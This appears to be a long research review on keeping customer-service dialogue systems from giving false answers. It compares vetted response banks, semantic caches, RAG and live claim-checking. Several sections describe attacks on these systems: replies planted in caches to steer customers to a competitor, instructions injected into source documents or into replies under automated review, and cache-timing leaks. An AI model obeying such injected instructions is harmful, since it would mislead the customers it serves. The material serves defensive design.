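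In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a helpline. They simulated a customer-service system and planted replies that steered customers who wanted to cancel a subscription towards a competitor. On average, 66 of the 100 test questions received a planted reply. It cost about 75 cents to generate 500 messages for planting.

None of these attacks works against a read-only bank, because a user's message never becomes an entry. A two-tier system such as Krites is only partly protected, since live answers still enter its unvetted tier. It also saves users' wordings and links them to vetted answers, so an attacker could try to get its judge to link a vetted answer to the wrong question.

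### Routes into a read-only bank

An attacker who cannot add replies at run time can try to corrupt the documents those replies are based on. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that turn source documents into industrial paperwork, such as hazard classifications and customs codes. Injected instructions succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65%). Instructions to falsify information worked best, with success rates of 74% to 97% depending on the task.

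Vetting can catch some of these attacks. If a document states the right deadline but also hides an instruction to give a later one, a reviewer who reads the visible rule will see that the candidate reply contradicts it. But if the attacker has changed the rule itself, the reply will match the document, and even a careful reviewer will approve it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that malicious source material can keep affecting answers across many queries and sessions. In a response bank, the effects can continue even after the document is corrected, because the replies already stored don't change with it.

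*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* considers the risk low when a company uses only internal documents, since the company can presumably find out which employee was responsible for an attack. That argument fails if the documents include customer reviews or suppliers' leaflets.

Attackers can also target the vetting step. An employee with permission to approve entries can add any sentence to the bank, and someone with access to the database can alter an entry after approval. Automated vetting is also vulnerable because a candidate reply can contain instructions for the model that checks it.

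Digital signatures protect entries after approval. When a reviewer approves an entry, software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the question, the reply and the date of the check. The running system verifies the signature before playing the reply and rejects any entry that has changed. The signature has to cover the question and the reply together, or an attacker could swap two genuine replies. Signing doesn't reduce coverage, but it doesn't help if the reviewer approves a false reply.

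An attacker can also word a query to trigger a genuine reply that doesn't answer it. *Enhancing adversarial resilience in semantic caching for secure retrieval augmented generation systems* (Afiffy, Fakhr and Maghraby, 2026) reports that malicious queries with minor wording changes can cause incorrect hits in systems like GPTCache. In a read-only bank, this usually misleads only the attacker. The attack can harm someone else if the attacker persuades a customer to paste in the prepared words, or if the reply triggers a payment or a cancellation.

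A stored reply can also embarrass the company if a user pairs it with a hostile question. A user might ask whether the bank cheats its customers, wording the question so that the system answers "Yes, you can do that in the app," and then publish a screenshot. Reviewers can prevent this by approving only replies that make sense without the question, such as "You can cancel a scheduled payment in the app."

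### What response times reveal

A stored reply usually arrives sooner than a live one, so its speed can reveal that it was cached. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) first described this leak in semantic caches, and *InputSnatch* (2024) found a clear difference between response times for cache hits and misses in GPTCache.

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, measured how much an attacker can learn from response times, using a semantic cache with questions on 40 medical topics and three live models. Cache hits were about 70 to 450 milliseconds faster than misses. From timing alone, an attacker could correctly tell whether someone had asked about a given topic 99.2% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The attacker could also pick the right topic out of ten in 96% to 99% of trials.

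A read-only set of stored replies reveals much less about its users, because the replies exist whether or not anybody has asked for them. A fast answer shows only that the developer prepared for the question. That could still reveal the developer's plans, for example if a retail bank stored replies about a branch closure before announcing it.

When one region of the cache receives a burst of questions about many different topics, Yan and Zhang's defence delays hits so that they look like misses. In their tests, this brought the attacker's success rate back to between 47% and 54% without delaying any ordinary user. Delaying every hit would be simpler but would lose the cache's speed advantage.

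Delaying cache hits may not fully hide them. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, studied prefix caches, which store a model's computation on the opening of a prompt for reuse. Even when a defence delayed a hit, requests queued behind it finished earlier, and an attacker could detect this by timing other requests of their own. Sun and Xiao prove that any benefit a user can observe from other people's stored content also reveals something about that content. Semantic caches may leak in the same way, since Cui and colleagues found that semantic cache hits also shorten the live model's queue.

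### Defences and their cost in coverage

The most effective defence against planted replies is to stop users' messages from creating entries. A semantic cache then loses every hit that depends on an earlier user's question. A response bank already works without these hits, because each entry needs approval. Its developers can collect unanswered questions and add vetted replies later, so coverage still grows, but more slowly.

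Giving each user a separate cache also prevents one user's entries from reaching another. However, Wu, Wang and colleagues note that one person rarely asks similar questions repeatedly, so most cache hits are lost. A read-only bank can safely serve all users from one store.

Stricter matching gives less certain protection. In the tests by Wu, Wang and colleagues, attacks kept working until the similarity threshold exceeded 0.95. Wu, Ying and colleagues found that attack success dropped sharply above 0.75, but they used a different embedding model, and their planted messages had to match other people's wordings of a request. Stricter matching also reduces coverage, as the GPTCache audit by Zou and colleagues showed.

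Another approach is to check each match before playing the reply. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on about 2,400 planted entries, with each method set to reject about 5% of valid hits. The table gives the share of planted entries that each of five methods blocked.

| Method | Wrong answer woven into the question | Wrong answer appended to the question | Key collision | Added delay per hit |
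|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 24% | 37% | 96% | none |
| Secret text added before embedding | 38% | 61% | 100% | none |
| Language model as judge | 72% | 70% | 100% | 4.4 s |
| Comparison with the start of a new live answer | 39% | 37% | 100% | 0.11 s |
| Deletion test | 82% | 96% | 98% | 0.00002 s |

The paper's own deletion test removes parts of the stored question and measures whether the rest is more similar to the new question. If so, the removed part may have produced the planted answer, and the test then checks whether the stored reply depends on it. In one replay of a query log, the test removed every planted hit and reduced the share of questions answered from the cache from 100% to 92.6%.

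Adding secret text before computing embeddings is meant to make the attacker's practice model less useful. This blocked every key collision here, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that it lowered their attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. The matching threshold may explain the difference, since a stricter threshold alone blocked 96% of the collisions in the table.

The comparison with a live answer comes from *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which generates the first 20 tokens of a new answer and plays the stored reply only if it starts similarly. In the paper's main tests, it let through at most 4% of successfully planted replies and still played the stored reply for 85% to 93% of harmless paraphrases. It did worse in the later comparison because a wrong answer can be worded almost the same as the right one. For example, a reply that gives the deadline as midnight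 on the day of payment starts just like the correct one. Liang and colleagues also found that 17% of attempts got through when the planted reply put the harmful text after the right answer.

Wu, Ying and colleagues had a language model review each match, which cut the average share of planted replies from 66% to 27%. GPTCache's developers adopted this filter as an option. It adds 0.2 to 3 seconds, which could take up all the time a voice agent has to reply.

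These checks are most useful for caches that store unreviewed text. In a vetted bank, they would still reject some good matches. If the bank answers 40% of turns, losing 5% of its valid hits lowers coverage to about 38%. Comparing replies with a live answer may also reject correct replies because, like vCache, it treats the live model as the standard.

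## Deployed systems and reported failures

Several companies sell dialogue systems that answer from approved text, and a few teams have had people check model-written lines before using them with the public. In most of these systems a language model can still write some of what users read or hear, often because of a default setting. Their developers have published very few counts of false replies.

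### Pre-Generative Conversational AI

Larsson presented the approach behind Talkamatic's dialogue plans in a poster abstract, *Pre-Generative Conversational AI* (2024). A language model drafts a plan from a text or a database description, people can edit the draft, and a rule-based dialogue manager runs it. Maraev and colleagues built a small open-source version and demonstrated it with the lecture-room conversation.

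GPT-4o wrote the three-step plan and a tiny database. After every turn, the dialogue manager updates its record of the open questions, the facts established so far and the remaining steps of the plan.

When a student asks where the lecture is, the manager adds the question to its stack and loads the plan for answering it. The plan's first step is to find out the course, so the manager asks "Which course?" and puts that question on top of the stack. The student says "Dialogue Systems 2". The manager treats this as an answer to the top question, records the course and takes the question off the stack. It finds out the day in the same way. It then uses the course and day to look up the room number, G212, in the database and answers the original question.

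The language model writes nothing during this conversation, so it cannot invent a room. But the database contains only one lecture, which GPT-4o copied from the sample conversation. If the sample had contained the wrong room, the system would have given that room to every student. A real system would use the university's timetable, and a reviewer would have to check that the plan looks up the right entry.

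The plan has a known flaw: it accepts "Thursday" as the name of a course. This would probably do little harm here, because the database has no course called Thursday, so the lookup would find nothing and the student would get no room. Maraev and colleagues suggest giving the model more sample conversations to prevent such mistakes. They also propose using language models to interpret what users say. A model doing this during the conversation could cause the dialogue manager to take the wrong step, though it still wouldn't word the reply.

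The demonstration shows that a model can draft a working plan, but it doesn't measure how often such plans mislead people. Maraev and colleagues call it a toy example that doesn't reflect how Talkamatic's product works, and they leave empirical evaluation to future work. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Talkamatic, and Larsson is its co-founder and Chief Science Officer, according to The European Chatbot's *Staffan Larsson* (2024).

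*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) proposes a similar division of work for expert systems, programs that give advice by applying rules. A language model drafts the knowledge base in a form a human expert can verify, such as a set of rules.

### Parlant: choosing a reply by drafting one

Parlant, software for building customer-service agents, selects approved replies by matching them to a draft answer, whereas an ordinary response bank matches them to the customer's question. In an example from Parlant's *Canned Responses*, a customer asks whether an item is in stock, and a language model drafts a message saying that it is. The software retrieves approved replies similar to the draft and fills in any slots, and the model picks the one that fits the draft best. The customer sees only the approved reply, "Yep, we have it. Should I add it to your cart?"

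This can improve matching, since the model processes the whole conversation and may identify what "it" refers to. However, the customer has to wait for the draft, so the design loses the time a stored reply normally saves.

A false draft can also lead the model to choose an approved reply that is false. The list in the example includes both a yes and a reply saying that the shop has just sold the last ones. If the model assumes that the item is available without checking, it will draft a yes and then choose the approved yes, even when the item is sold out. A reviewer could reasonably have approved both replies, because each is true on some days.

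Parlant offers a partial remedy by making a reply with a slot for tool data eligible only if the tool has supplied that data. For example, the agent can't use a reply containing a transaction number unless a tool has returned one. "Yep, we have it" has no such slot, so the agent could still use it without checking stock. The shop could replace it with "We have [number] left", which the agent could use only after a stock check.

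A Parlant agent's mode affects how much unapproved text customers receive. In strict mode, the agent can send only approved replies, or a fixed message when none fits. In fluid mode, the default according to Parlant's *Message Generation*, the model can write freely. Composited mode also produces new text, but two pages of Parlant's documentation differ on whether it rewrites the draft in the style of the approved replies or generates text to connect approved fragments.

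Developers can also allow text generated during the conversation in strict mode. A template may contain a "generative" slot, which the model fills from the conversation. A tool can return a complete answer, possibly written by a model, for the agent to choose. Developers can replace the fixed no-match message with one written by a program. The model also generates short openings such as "Got it" unless developers supply their own.

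Parlant describes approved replies as "completely eliminating" the risk of hallucinated output, but its documentation gives no error counts for these replies. Parlant also reports that its prompting method succeeded in 90.2% of its own tests, compared with 81.5% for direct prompting. Those tests measured whether the model followed instructions, and a model can follow instructions and still state something false.

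### Amazon's similarity bands and Rasa's rephrasing

*Reducing hallucinations in LLM agents with a verified semantic cache*, published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a design that compares each question with those in a read-only store of question-answer pairs, which people prepare and verify. If the question is more than 80% similar to a stored one, the system returns the stored answer word for word. If the similarity is between 60% and 80%, a language model writes the reply using the stored answer as an example. Below 60%, the model replies without a stored answer.

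AWS demonstrated the design with three questions about new features of Bedrock Agents, its tool for building AI assistants. The store held a verified answer about one such feature, a custom orchestrator.

| Question | Similarity | Source of the reply | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What were some new features announced for Bedrock Agents during reinvent 2024? | 0.92 | Stored answer | 0.44 s |
| What are the newest features for Bedrock Agents? | 0.64 | Model guided by the stored answer | 12.8 s |
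| Tell me about a new feature for Amazon Bedrock Agents | 0.53 | Model alone | 13.6 s |

The stored answer would have suited the third question, but the similarity was too low for the system to use it. AWS warns that the model may hallucinate in this band, and it appears to have done so here, describing Bedrock as a service that provides computing capacity for running applications. Bedrock is a service for building applications with AI models. The middle band gave a correct answer but saved less than a second, so it would be far too slow for a telephone call.

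Another AWS example shows how the top band can fail. A user asks when the company's re:Invent conference is happening "this year". The similarity is 85%, so the system returns the stored dates for December 2024. A year later, the same question would get the same score and the same outdated dates, though the user might notice because the reply names the year. AWS recommends reviewing the stored answers periodically and experimenting with the thresholds. The 80% threshold needs testing because the banking study had a plainly wrong match at 84.9%, though scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable.

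Rasa, which makes software for building chatbots, offers developers an optional rephraser. After the system chooses an approved reply, the rephraser sends it and the conversation to a language model, which rewords the reply to sound more natural. Rasa warns that the new wording may not keep the exact meaning of the original.

A low temperature setting makes Rasa's rephraser less likely to change a reply's meaning but doesn't rule it out. Rasa also warns of prompt injection, because the rephraser's prompt includes the user's messages. Rasa lists a fault in which the rephraser can replace the closing offer of further help with a reworded answer from the system's document search.

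By default, the product rephrases its built-in replies but not the replies that developers write. A company that wants customers to receive only approved sentences therefore has to override the built-in replies. With Parlant, the company has to select strict mode, and with AWS's design, it has to replace live generation in both lower bands with a refusal or a transfer to a person.

Other companies sell matching without rewriting. Futurum Group's *Creative Virtual Using Vectorization to Limit ChatGPT Hallucination* describes a system that uses embeddings to match questions to a company's stored knowledge. Creative Virtual mentions one commercial customer in Australia. It calls the method "zero-risk", which is too strong because the system can still match a question incorrectly.

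### Ghostwriter: model drafts for video games

Video games have long used short recorded or written lines, known as barks, that play when something happens, such as a guard shouting on seeing the player. Ubisoft's *The Convergence of AI and Creativity* (2023) introduced Ghostwriter, a tool that drafts barks. A scriptwriter describes a character and a situation, and the tool offers two versions, one of which the writer can choose and edit. These choices also serve as training data, so that later drafts come closer to what writers want.

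Francis (2023) reports in *Here are more details on Ubisoft's Ghostwriter AI tool from GDC 2023* that writers could discard the tool's drafts and mostly used it to paraphrase. A game may need ten ways for a soldier to say "I'm reloading!", and writing that many variations is tedious. Ubisoft did not use Ghostwriter for cinematic scenes or the history of its fictional worlds, where a wrong detail would matter more.

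Barks also avoid much of the matching problem. The game tracks when a soldier is reloading, so it can pick a line from the right group without interpreting anybody's words. A helpline could do something similar by letting customers press a button for "cancel a payment", though the conversation would be less natural.

The only figures Francis reports are rough patterns in what writers accepted. They often accepted paraphrases meant to sound confident or excited and rejected almost all of those meant to sound curious. This suggests that the writers didn't just approve whatever the tool gave them. But they were judging style, so their choices don't show whether reviewers would catch a false statement. PocketGamer.biz's *Ubisoft clarify the use of AI-script writing Ghostwriter* reported that Ubisoft had not yet implemented the tool, so the 2023 accounts describe a production method, not players'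 experience of it.

### ELLA: prepared stories with live follow-ups

ELLA, a storytelling robot for children aged four to six, combines checked material with live conversation. Antony, Cao and colleagues (*ELLA*, 2026) placed it in the homes of ten children for eight days. Parents chose four words for each child to learn. GPT-5 wrote short stories that used these words. It also wrote three questions for each story, asking whether the child liked it, what happened in it, and how the new word applied to the child's own life.

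The researchers read all 320 stories and their prepared questions before the deployment. Each child heard about 14 stories on average, so more than half of the checked stories went unused. The robot needed four stories ready per child each day in case the child wanted them all. This is a drawback of preparing personal material, since an unused story about one child's favourite subject may not suit anyone else.

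The robot asked two live follow-ups after each question about the plot or the new word. Another language model wrote these based on what the child had just said. A separate model, Llama Guard, screened them for unsafe content, and if it flagged one, the model that had written it wrote a new one. No person checked the follow-ups before the robot asked them.

Some live replies made factual claims. When a child talked about a roller coaster, the robot explained that an adventure is "a fun, special trip where you try new things". That is a reasonable definition for a small child, but the same process could produce a wrong one. A filter for unsafe content isn't designed to catch that kind of error. Antony and colleagues don't report how many of the live definitions were accurate.

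Mistakes in speech recognition caused false feedback. Sometimes a child gave the right answer and the robot responded as though it was wrong. At other times, the robot said goodbye after a child had asked for another story. One child concluded that the robot "doesn't want to talk to me". The researchers describe these failures but don't count them, so the rate of false feedback can't be calculated.

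They also removed requests asking children to show the robot a somersault, because a child might get hurt. A fact-checker would have passed these requests because they contain no false statements.

The researchers saw no unsafe or inappropriate content in the logs, and no parent reported feeling uneasy about the robot's behaviour. On average, the children knew 2.6 more of their four words after the eight days than before. The study had no comparison group, so some of that gain may have come from parents, who chose the words and often sat in on the sessions. Neither result measures how often the robot said something false.

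### Tessa: a scripted chatbot that gained generated answers

Tessa was a chatbot that led women at risk of an eating disorder through a prevention course. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, funded its development and later offered it to the public. The company Cass operated it. In 2023, NEDA withdrew Tessa after the chatbot gave dieting advice to a woman who had had an eating disorder.

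The original version of Tessa, an eating disorder prevention chatbot, used replies people had written in advance, which sometimes did not fit what users had said. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, reviewed its conversations with 2,409 people. When Tessa asked users what they liked about themselves, one replied that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight, and Tessa praised her for recognising a moment of confidence.

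Tessa's writers had prepared one response to each open question. It suited the answer they expected, but users said things they had not foreseen. The team replaced most of the general praise with neutral sentences. It also used software that classified comments as positive, negative or unsure, so that Tessa could choose a more fitting reply.

After many of these changes, the team reviewed another 26,305 lines of user comments and found several errors, all minor. This suggests that the fixes helped, but the review was quick. Each reviewer had up to two hours a month to read 4,000 to 5,000 lines of conversation, or less than two seconds a line. The reviewers had no scoring guide and judged for themselves which replies were bad enough to discuss.

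Cass later added generated answers to the chatbot's scripted ones. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a 2022 systems upgrade had included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI.

In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorder consultant, asked Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) chatbot, how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa gave her targets for losing weight and restricting calories. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took the chatbot down within 24 hours. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) also reports the withdrawal and NEDA's admission that Tessa "may have given" harmful information.

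NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about the new feature and that it would not have approved it, but Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA attributed the harmful advice to the added feature, but the published accounts include no system log showing which part of the software wrote the replies to Maxwell.

In an earlier complaint, in October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder organisation sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose healthy snacks over unhealthy ones. Rauws said this text came from the script, not from generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denied that her team had written it or designed Tessa to offer it. If Rauws is right, someone put unsuitable advice into the fixed replies. A log of where each sentence came from and who approved it could have resolved the dispute.

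Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that even the original Tessa was not truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge users' comments. They have a fair point about how it chose replies, but the original still differed from the upgraded version because an algorithm that selects written sentences can't compose a diet plan. They also warn against assuming that a chatbot's test results still hold after a software upgrade. Researchers had tested the original Tessa in a randomised trial, but that trial could not show that the upgraded version's generated answers were safe.

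The dieting advice might have passed an ordinary fact-check, and Maxwell herself said it could sound harmless to a general listener. It was dangerous for people with eating disorders, so a reviewer needed to know about those disorders as well as nutrition. Tessa is strong evidence that live generation can undo the safeguards of a scripted system, but weaker evidence about hallucination, because the reported advice was not clearly false.

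### Why few reported errors prove little

The published accounts of these systems count different things, and most come from the people who built them.

| System | Who reports on it | What they counted | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Generative Conversational AI | Researchers, two of three with ties to the seller | One example that passed automated tests | None |
| Parlant | Its maker | Instructions followed in the maker's tests | Other prompting methods |
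| AWS's verified cache | Its maker | Similarity and response time for three questions | One question per similarity band |
| Rasa's rephraser | Its maker | Nothing | Examples with and without rephrasing |
| Creative Virtual | A technology research firm quoting the company | One commercial customer | None |
| Ghostwriter | Ubisoft and the trade press | Rough patterns in writers' choices | Different emotions |
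| ELLA | Its developers | Stories heard, words learned and types of follow-up | Before and after, with no control group |
| Tessa, scripted | Its developers | Problems found in conversations with 2,409 users | Before and after changes, without a common scoring guide |
| Tessa, upgraded | News media, quoting NEDA, Cass and users | Individual complaints | None |

None of these accounts gives the share of replies that were false. For the commercial products, the lack of reported failures is weak evidence that they work, because a failure becomes public only if a user notices it and complains to somebody who publishes the complaint. Callers often miss errors, as the simulated utility calls showed, and a company has little reason to publicise the ones it finds.

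Suppose a system gives 100,000 answers, 1% of them are false, and one false answer in a thousand leads to a public report. The system has then misinformed users 1,000 times, but there is still a 37% chance that nobody has reported an error. A flawless system would have no reports, so having no reports is only 2.7 times as likely for a flawless system as for this one. That is modest evidence for a claim as strong as flawlessness.

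Small demonstrations provide even less evidence of accuracy. AWS showed one question that received a stored answer, and the answer was right, but a system that was wrong 95% of the time would pass that test one time in twenty.

User surveys can cover more people but usually don't measure factual accuracy. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction with a rule-based chatbot in everyday use. Satisfied users may have received accurate information or believed a friendly reply that was wrong.

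Companies with many customers may need far more evidence than any of these accounts provide. In TAO Daily's *Solving LLM Hallucinations in Conversational, Customer-Facing Use Cases*, Parlant's technical lead, Yam Marcovitz, describes a large enterprise that asked to use Parlant with generation turned off. Marcovitz writes that even a 0.01% error rate is unacceptable for agents serving millions of users a month. To show with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than that, an auditor would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen replies and find no errors.

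We can't work out an error rate from reported failures either. Maxwell knew enough about eating disorders to recognise the danger in Tessa's advice, and she tried the chatbot because NEDA was promoting it as its helpline closed. Nobody has published how many other users asked similar questions after the upgrade, or what Tessa told them.

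## Comparisons with replies generated and checked live

No published experiment appears to have run a vetted response bank and a strong live system from 2026 on the same questions and counted each one's false answers. Park and colleagues compared stored answers with live ones, but nobody had vetted the stored answers, and the scores measured wording. Zhou and colleagues checked answers against references, but their cache stored unvetted text. Lewis and White compared ChatGPT with a small trained model, but both generated their answers live.

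A company with recorded calls could compare the two systems by putting the same questions to both, including those that the reply bank passes to its fallback, and having people judge every answer against the current rules. It would need about 2,300 questions per system to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% error rate from a 1% error rate. For now, any comparison has to combine studies that used different questions, models and definitions of error.

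### Retrieval-augmented generation

The usual live alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes each reply from documents retrieved for the question. Developers first split the documents into passages and index them. When a question arrives, software searches for passages that share its words or have similar embeddings, then puts the best few into the model's prompt with an instruction to answer from them.

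A response bank can answer a question only if somebody foresaw it, whereas RAG needs only documents that contain the answer. For example, if a customer asks whether the usual cancellation deadline applies to a payment to Japan, the search might return the rules for domestic and foreign payments, and the model could compare them. However, the search may miss the rule on foreign payments, or the model may misstate a rule it was given. Both kinds of system will give wrong answers if the rules they rely on are out of date.

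*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a helpline. It replayed 100 customer-support interactions several times through four systems and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any factual claim not in the retrieved support articles. Three ordinary versions of RAG hallucinated in 4.8% to 6.2% of answers. The full system, which had to prefer retrieved articles to the model's own knowledge, hallucinated in less than 0.1%. It also gave complete answers more often (88%, compared with 75% to 79%).

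An error rate below 0.1% would leave a response bank almost nothing to improve, but the evidence for such a low rate is weak. Repeated runs of 100 interactions provide less evidence than a thousand separate questions would. Even if none of the 100 had produced an error, the true share of interactions with errors could be as high as 3%. The judge was another language model whose evaluations agreed with human labels 87% of the time, which is too low to establish an error rate of one in a thousand.

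In a two-week trial with real users, the system also raised the self-service rate for questions by 9 percentage points. This doesn't show that its answers were true, because a user who believes a wrong answer may not ask to speak to a person either.

LinkedIn's system used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested stronger models on harder material: the European Union's data-protection regulation (GDPR) in English and a national civil code in French. Their best system combined GPT-5 with keyword search. The evidence did not support at least one claim in 20.1% of its answers on the GDPR and 8.3% of its answers on the civil code. Only 1.5% of the individual claims about the GDPR and 1.2% of those about the civil code were unsupported.

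The two sets of figures differ because the answers were long. GPT-5's answers about the GDPR averaged 17.9 claims. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 24% of such answers would contain at least one unsupported claim, which is close to the observed 20.1%. At the same rate, only about 3% of short spoken replies with two claims would contain one.

The search method affected the results as much as the model did. Switching to embedding-based search raised GPT-5's rates to 36.2% of answers on the GDPR and 22.0% on the civil code, but lowered GPT-4's rates. Das and colleagues also report the share of answers containing a claim that the evidence contradicted. For the best system on the civil code, this share is 16.6%, twice the share with any unsupported claim. That is impossible under the paper's definitions, so its figures for contradicted claims are unreliable.

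Models released in 2026 still add unsupported facts. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, ranks models by how often they do this when summarising documents. CodingFleet reproduces the May 2026 results, including 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. A helpline using these models would probably have lower rates, because Vectara deliberately used harder documents than in its earlier ranking and a summary contains more claims than a spoken answer.

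Error rates also depend heavily on the judge. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three language models judged the same 916 answers after an automatic repair. Qwen labelled 65.2% of them hallucinatory, and Gemma labelled 97.7%. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

### False premises

Live models are especially likely to make errors when a question contains a false assumption. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on such questions in a set written by legal experts. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) tested a system designed to prevent these errors. It searches trusted sources and then the wider web, checks each claim in its answer, and apologises if it finds no support. The system still made unsupported claims in response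 to false premises, though it used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

A bank customer might ask, "My payment goes out today, so how do I cancel it before midnight?" A live model may explain how to cancel without mentioning that the deadline has passed. A stored reply doesn't change to fit the customer's assumption, so one that includes "You can cancel a scheduled payment in the app until midnight on the day before it is due" corrects the mistake without the system having to detect it. A stored reply that gives only the steps would be as misleading as the live one.

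### Checking claims during the conversation

A live system can also check its draft claim by claim before the user receives it. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for legal questions. A search retrieves eight passages. One model, the Drafter, writes an answer in a fixed structure and cites a passage for each claim. A second model, the Critic, receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning. It splits the draft into single claims and labels each one supported, partly supported, unsupported or wrongly cited.

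In one example, the draft cited clause 9 of a contract for the claim that the contract did not address the ownership of intellectual property. The Critic labelled this claim unsupported because clause 9 is about revenue sharing. GANDR released the answer anyway. It releases any draft with the right structure and valid citation markers, and attaches the Critic's labels for the reader to consult.

The researchers had tried releasing an answer only if at least 95% of its claims passed the Critic's check. The Critic was not reliable enough for this. It sent almost every answer back for rewriting, and the rewriting made the answers worse. Accuracy, the share of answers that reached the right conclusion and cited only passages that the search returned, fell from 70.8% to 48.1%.

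Judged against two annotators trained in law, the Critic caught 88% of the weakly supported claims, and 20% of its warnings were false alarms, which makes it useful to a lawyer who will check the warnings. Qian and colleagues credit none of GANDR's accuracy to the Critic. GANDR as a whole beat the best simpler system by 11.3 percentage points with an open 30-billion-parameter model, but by only 3.2 points (80.0% to 76.8%) with the stronger GPT-5.4.

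GANDR costs 3.0 to 3.3 times as much to run as that simpler system. The audit also adds delay, because the Critic can't start until the draft is complete. If a model wrote 100 tokens a second, and the draft and the audit took 200 tokens each, the caller would wait four seconds before hearing anything. A full audit of this kind is therefore too slow for a spoken exchange, and its list of labels would be of no use to the caller.

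Smaller checkers are fast enough to use during a live conversation. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact model trained to mark each word of a reply as supported or unsupported by the retrieved documents. Running one check at a time, the model takes about 16 milliseconds for a short text and 67 milliseconds for one of 24,000 tokens. A voice agent could therefore check a reply sentence by sentence. If it generates 100 tokens a second, a 20-token opening sentence takes 0.2 seconds to write, and checking it brings the added delay to less than 0.3 seconds. The agent can write and check the next sentence while the caller listens to the first.

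The fast checker misses more than the slow one. On documents averaging 17,500 tokens, it found 55% of the hallucinated material researchers had planted. An older type of checker found 6%, because it could read only about the first 8,000 tokens and the relevant evidence was often later in the document. A helpline could improve on both figures by keeping its documents short.

Yu and Xing (2026), in *LatentAudit*, instead looked for signs of unsupported answers in the model's internal state as it wrote. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.96 to 0.98 on medical questions and 0.91 to 0.93 on general ones. The detectors in earlier sections scored much lower, but on different tests. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a closed model don't have.

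In the study of 916 answers, deleting unsupported claims left fewer judged hallucinations than letting a model rewrite them. But deletion can also remove true information. In one case, a claim combined an unsupported date with a correct prison sentence, and deleting it removed both. In a phone call, the rejected sentence may be the whole answer, so the system would need a fallback, as a response bank does.

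### Answers that only quote

A live system can quote its documents instead of writing its own replies. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for more than 114,000 research papers on computational linguistics. After a search finds likely passages, a small model marks the words in each one that answer the question. Software then copies those words exactly, so the system can't invent a sentence.

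To test the marking step, the researchers took 20 questions with five retrieved passages each and highlighted the parts that best answered each question. They found nothing relevant in 53 of the 100 passages. Of the words their model selected, 65% were among those they had highlighted, but it selected only 45% of the highlighted words. Its combined score on these two measures was 53.6, compared with 48.7 for the best large language model they tried. Their model selected nothing from 60 passages, so it missed at least seven relevant ones.

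People can reasonably disagree about which sentences best answer a question, so these scores are not error rates. Recski and colleagues did the highlighting themselves and describe it as difficult and subjective. They also used questions written by a language model. The test still shows that choosing what to quote is hard, even when the wording is safe.

An accurate quotation can still come from the wrong source. A language model had used a 1991 paper to write a question about the conditions under which a particular parsing method treats two sequences as equivalent, but the search returned passages from four other papers on similar methods. A user who received a quotation from one of these could have mistaken another method's conditions for the ones they wanted.

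The paper's title calls this approach "hallucination-free", which is correct if a hallucination is text that isn't in the source. A similar claim holds for a response bank, because in both designs the wording exists before the user asks. Either system can still select the wrong text.

A reviewer approves a stored reply as an answer to a particular question, but nobody has checked how a quotation reads without its surrounding text. Suppose the bank's rule book says, "You can cancel until midnight on the day before payment. For payments abroad, the deadline is noon." If the system quotes only the first sentence to the customer with a payment to Japan, the quotation is accurate but misleads the customer. A careful reviewer would have put both deadlines in one reply or limited the reply to domestic payments.

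Quoting doesn't require a list of predicted questions. It covers everything the documents state, including new text as soon as it is indexed. The marking model took an average of 0.47 seconds per passage on an ordinary processor, so processing five passages one after another would take more than two seconds. Faster hardware could shorten this delay. Sentences from a rule book may also sound awkward when a machine reads them aloud.

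### Being right once and being right every time

A helpline answers the same question thousands of times, so one correct answer in a test is weak evidence of its reliability. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

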